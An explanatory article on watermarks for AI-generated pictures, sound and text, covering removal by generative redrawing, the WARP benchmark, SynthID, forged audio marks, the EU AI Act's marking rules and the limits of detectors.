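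In the experiments, marks were easier to remove than the theorem guarantees, because real detectors don't have the original picture and are far from ideal. The tests covered four post-hoc watermarks, all of which detectors found in every picture before the attack. For three of them, a generative model could rebuild the pictures so that detectors missed more than 99 percent of the marks. The fourth, StegaStamp, was much harder to remove. It changes pixel values by about 10 steps, compared with 2 or 3 for the others, and a larger mark needs more noise to hide it. But StegaStamp also blurs pictures noticeably, so it no longer meets premise 2.

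The rebuilt pictures weren't exact copies either. For one of the marks, Zhao and colleagues report 98 percent removal, with rebuilt pictures that typically differed from the originals by up to 8 steps, several times more than the mark had changed them. Many people might see that difference with the two pictures side by side, but someone who sees only the rebuilt one has nothing to compare it with.

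### Marks with no original

The argument doesn't apply to in-generation watermarks because premise 1 is false for them. A model that uses a key to steer its random choices never makes an unmarked version of the picture. Without the key, it might have drawn a different cat on a different chair, so the mark can affect the layout of the whole picture. Viewers won't notice because they don't know what else the model might have drawn. The distance between the marked picture and any unmarked one can be so large that the theorem sets no useful limit.

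Zhao and colleagues suggest this reply themselves. They found that Tree-Ring, which puts a pattern into the noise a diffusion model starts from, resisted their attack. They call such marks somewhat "visible", since a marked and an unmarked picture from the same prompt can look different. But a viewer who saw both could not tell which one had the mark.

*WARP*, a 2026 benchmark of 32 image watermarks, compared pictures from six generators with and without a watermark added during generation, using several automatic measures of quality. The differences were small, and neither version was consistently better. On one standard measure of how closely a set of generated pictures resembles real photographs, the watermarked pictures did slightly better for five of the six generators.

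The reply shows only that the proof doesn't cover in-generation marks, so experiments are needed to find out whether they survive. Anyone can also get an unmarked picture of the same subject by generating one with a different model. Each in-generation mark also works only with the kind of generator it was designed for, and can't be added to a photograph that already exists. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google chose a post-hoc mark for SynthID partly because one encoder can work with all its current and future models.

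### What the WARP benchmark found

WARP tests 26 post-hoc watermarks and 6 in-generation ones against 34 attacks. These include ordinary edits such as compression and cropping, filters that remove noise, programs designed to erase watermarks, and generative models that redraw the picture. The table shows the average share of payload bits that decoders misread for 24 of the post-hoc watermarks. Guessing would give 50 percent.

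| What happened to the picture | Small pictures (299 × 299) | Large pictures (2,040 × 1,300) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 20% | 7% |
| Clean-up filters | 17.2% | 8.8% |
| Redrawing by a generative model | 37.1% | 30.6% |
| All attacks | 20.8% | 14.7% |

With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, detectors found 59.0 percent of the attacked marks in small pictures and 72.5 percent in large ones. Most decoders shrink a picture to between 224 and 512 pixels before reading it, which averages out fine damage. Shrinking helps much less after a generative model has redrawn the picture, because redrawing replaces the content that held the mark.

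The averages combine methods that performed very differently. The decoders for StegaStamp and Robust-Wide, a watermark from 2024, misread 8 to 11 percent of the bits on every collection of pictures, while the decoder for a 2007 method misread about 34 percent. Among ordinary edits, rotating a picture by anything other than a right angle did the most damage, because the decoder then looks for the pattern in the wrong places. Watermarks with a built-in way to realign the picture survived these rotations better.

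Two in-generation marks, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, remained much easier to detect than post-hoc marks after a generative model had redrawn the picture. The exception among in-generation marks was METR, which has only 10 bits and was weak in general. Adding a post-hoc mark did almost no harm to in-generation marks other than METR. Most post-hoc marks survived a second mark of a different kind, but a second mark of the same kind usually erased the first unless the method used a key.

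These results favour marks added during generation, though no mark in the benchmark survived every attack. The benchmark tests a fixed list of attacks, and an attacker who studies one mark may do better. One attack on the list can already forge or remove some in-generation marks using a single picture.

SynthID isn't among the 32 marks. Rijo reports that Google tested the version it offers to partners against 30 kinds of edit, including colour changes, noise, overlays, compression and rotation. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector found 99.72 percent of marks under the harshest versions of these edits, compared with 83.37 percent for the next best method. When Google combined several edits at full strength, the detection rates were 98.06 and 55.96 percent. This is good evidence that SynthID survives ordinary edits. But the published categories don't include redrawing by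 a generative model, which did the most damage to post-hoc marks in WARP.

The false positive rate matters more as the number of files grows. At 0.1 percent, a service that checks a billion unmarked files will wrongly flag a million of them. Stricter limits on false positives favour marks with longer payloads. Detection of HiDDeN, a 30-bit mark from 2018, fell from 82 percent at a false positive rate of 10 percent to 1 percent at a rate of 1 in 100 million. An unmarked picture will match at least 29 of 30 bits by chance about three times in 100 million, so at the stricter limit the decoder has to read all 30 correctly. With a 256-bit mark, the decoder can misread almost a third of the bits and still meet that limit.

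### Ordinary edits that redraw the picture

People often use generative models to edit pictures without any thought of removing a mark. They might ask for evening light, or drag a chair across a room, and many editing tools rebuild the whole picture to do it. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, argue that such edits can erase post-hoc marks by accident. A diffusion editor adds noise to its internal representation of the picture and then removes it while making the requested change. They estimate the strength of the mark relative to the noise as

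SNR = a ‖Jδ‖² / ((1 − a) d)

Here δ is the mark, J describes how the editor's representation responds to it, d is the number of values in the representation, and *a* is the share of the original signal's power that remains after the editor adds noise. Stronger edits use a smaller *a*. Gu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of post-hoc marks, the information left about the payload falls towards zero as the edit gets stronger.

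A detector may still find a watermark when the SNR is low, because the formula gives an average per value and the detector can pool all the values. Suppose the representation has 16,384 values and the SNR is 1/1,000. An ideal detector's d′ would be the square root of 16.4, or about 4, which is enough to find 95 percent of marks at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The second half of the edit may do more harm, since the editor has been trained to remove faint patterns that look like noise. Experiments are needed to measure how much survives, and the results in the paper's tables are hypothetical.

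WARP tested watermarks against redrawing attacks, including two editors that change a picture according to instructions. Post-hoc marks generally did badly against redrawing, but the most consistent of them was Robust-Wide, which its designers trained to survive instructed edits. An editing tool can also add its own mark to the finished picture, which would correctly record that an AI tool had altered it.

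### Marks in sound

Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, on more than 200,000 clips. No watermark survived every distortion. Changing the pitch left every watermark with fewer than 60 percent of its bits readable, even when a program predicted that the result would still sound good. A change of pitch moves the pattern away from where the decoder searches for it, as rotation does in a picture.

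Timbre, a learned watermark with a 10-bit payload, was the toughest overall. It withstood compression, added noise, changes of speed and every other direct edit to the file except changes of pitch. It repeats its pattern throughout the recording, so a decoder can still find enough of it when the timing changes or a piece is missing.

People also copy sound by playing it aloud and recording it again. With the microphone half a metre from the loudspeaker, only Timbre and WavMark stayed well above chance, and at 2.5 metres and beyond most marks were close to chance. Wen and colleagues tested only five clips for each mark, so the ranking is uncertain, but most of the drops were large.

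Voice conversion, which generates speech again in another voice, is the audio counterpart of redrawing a picture. It reduced accuracy for all seven watermarks tested to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. All seven were added after the audio was made, so the result doesn't show how well watermarks added during generation would survive.

When the researchers trained text-to-speech models on recordings that carried the Timbre watermark, the models' new speech carried it too, and the decoder read almost all of the bits. The models had apparently learned the mark as part of the speaker's voice. A singer who marked every recording with Timbre could use this to show that someone had trained a model on those recordings. The other marks in the test didn't transfer this way.

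### Forged marks

A watermark can also mislead people if someone adds it to a file that shouldn't have it. For example, a politician could dismiss a genuine recording as fake if it carried the mark of an AI speech generator. In *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) took marks that AudioSeal had generated for some speakers and added them to genuine recordings of other people. The detector accepted 22 percent of these forgeries at its default threshold, and 60 percent when the forgers could consult the detector while choosing which mark to add.

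The claim that the forged marks are inaudible rests on weak evidence. It relies on PESQ, a program that predicts speech quality, with a target score of 3.4 out of about 4.5, and no listening test is reported. Faint noise might not matter to a forger, because a listener without the clean recording could blame it on a cheap microphone.

Running marked speech through a standard program for reducing background noise pushed about 62 percent of the marks below the detector's default threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector would still have separated all the marked recordings from all the unmarked ones. But lowering the threshold is not a remedy when there are forgeries, because it also lets more of them through.

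Faziludeen and colleagues simulated a platform on which 94 percent of clips are ordinary speech, 2 percent are AI speech with an intact watermark, 2 percent are AI speech after noise reduction and 2 percent are real speech with a forged watermark. When set to best balance the two kinds of error, the detector missed 1.6 percent of the AI clips and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the real ones. They estimate that someone who watches 81 clips a day would get about one false warning and miss about one fake a day. The estimate for false warnings is right, but the one for missed fakes is far too high. Only about three of the 81 clips would be AI speech, so the viewer would miss one roughly every three weeks. False warnings are the bigger problem, since more than a quarter of all warnings would be wrong.

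TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them* describes a 2023 study in which Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues removed watermarks from AI-generated images and forged them on human-made ones. Feizi said there was "no hope" for watermarks that make only small, invisible changes. Many current watermarks survive ordinary handling, so his claim is too sweeping if it includes that, but it fits the results on deliberate redrawing.

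### Who has to mark, and who can read

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* quotes the main requirement, that outputs be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods must be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", a necessary qualification because redrawing can damage post-hoc marks. Systems that only assist with minor editing are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

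The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 31 July, two days before the rules took effect. Regulators presume that companies that sign and follow the code are meeting their obligations. About 190 organisations have signed. 82 of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the part on marking, and 152 signed the part on telling the public.

Pictures, video and sound are the easiest to check, because the SynthID Detector is open to the public. When the detector launched in October, Google reported that more than 180 billion items carried the mark, up from over 100 billion in May (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). Google and its partners had therefore been marking more than half a billion items a day.

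Outsiders still can't use the detector freely. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the service bars bulk queries, deletes uploads after returning a result, and keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. Limiting queries makes sense given the AudioSeal experiment, where access to the detector nearly tripled the forgers' success. But the limit makes it harder for a researcher or a newspaper to check thousands of files, or to measure how often the detector is wrong.

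Readers of text have even less access to detectors. The public SynthID Detector doesn't accept text. When Anthropic began marking Claude's output, it promised further documentation on how others could detect the marks. Until a company provides a detector, a teacher or an editor can't check for that company's watermark.

Text marks survive light editing if the text is long. When 600 of 1,000 word choices match the key, the score (z) is 6.3. If somebody rewords half of the 1,000 choices, about 550 will match and the score drops to 3.2. About one in 1,300 unmarked texts would score that high. With only 100 choices, the same editing lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.0, which one in six unmarked texts would reach. Retyping, which The Next Web lists among the ways to lose a text mark, removes invisible characters but not a mark in the choice of words.

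### What a mark tells people

The best argument for machine-readable marks is that software can check far more files than human reviewers could. A platform could look for marks in every upload and attach a visible label automatically. A visible logo is easier for people to understand but also easy to crop out, as the maker of the Maduro picture did.

Viewers learn nothing from the mark alone, so someone has to turn it into a notice on the screen. Under Article 50(4), that duty falls mainly on *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems to make and publish content. They must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Even if a company marks every picture perfectly, most people who see the pictures may therefore never learn that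 they are marked.

A watermark can also contradict other evidence in the same file. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's history, separate from any watermark in the pixels. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-generated pictures with a valid C2PA record that mentioned only ordinary editing, while a watermark in the same pictures identified them as AI-generated. Each check passed on its own, because the signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. A program that compared the record with the watermark sorted all 3,500 test images correctly. These included 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot, so the watermark survived that handling every time.

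Another worry is that people will trust whatever the detectors don't flag. Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that marks and detectors may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. Constantin (2026) warns in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that the detector can't catch every AI fake. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Suppose half the pictures someone checks are AI-generated, and the detector can read a mark on half of those. A clean result then lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50 percent to 33 percent, which is useful evidence, but a viewer who takes it to mean "real" will still be wrong one time in three.

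People can also read too much into a positive result. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* argues that nobody should treat a text watermark as conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, because people use AI for many legitimate purposes. Claude's translations also carry the watermark, so a student who wrote an essay in Vietnamese and had Claude translate it could come under the same suspicion as one who had Claude write it.
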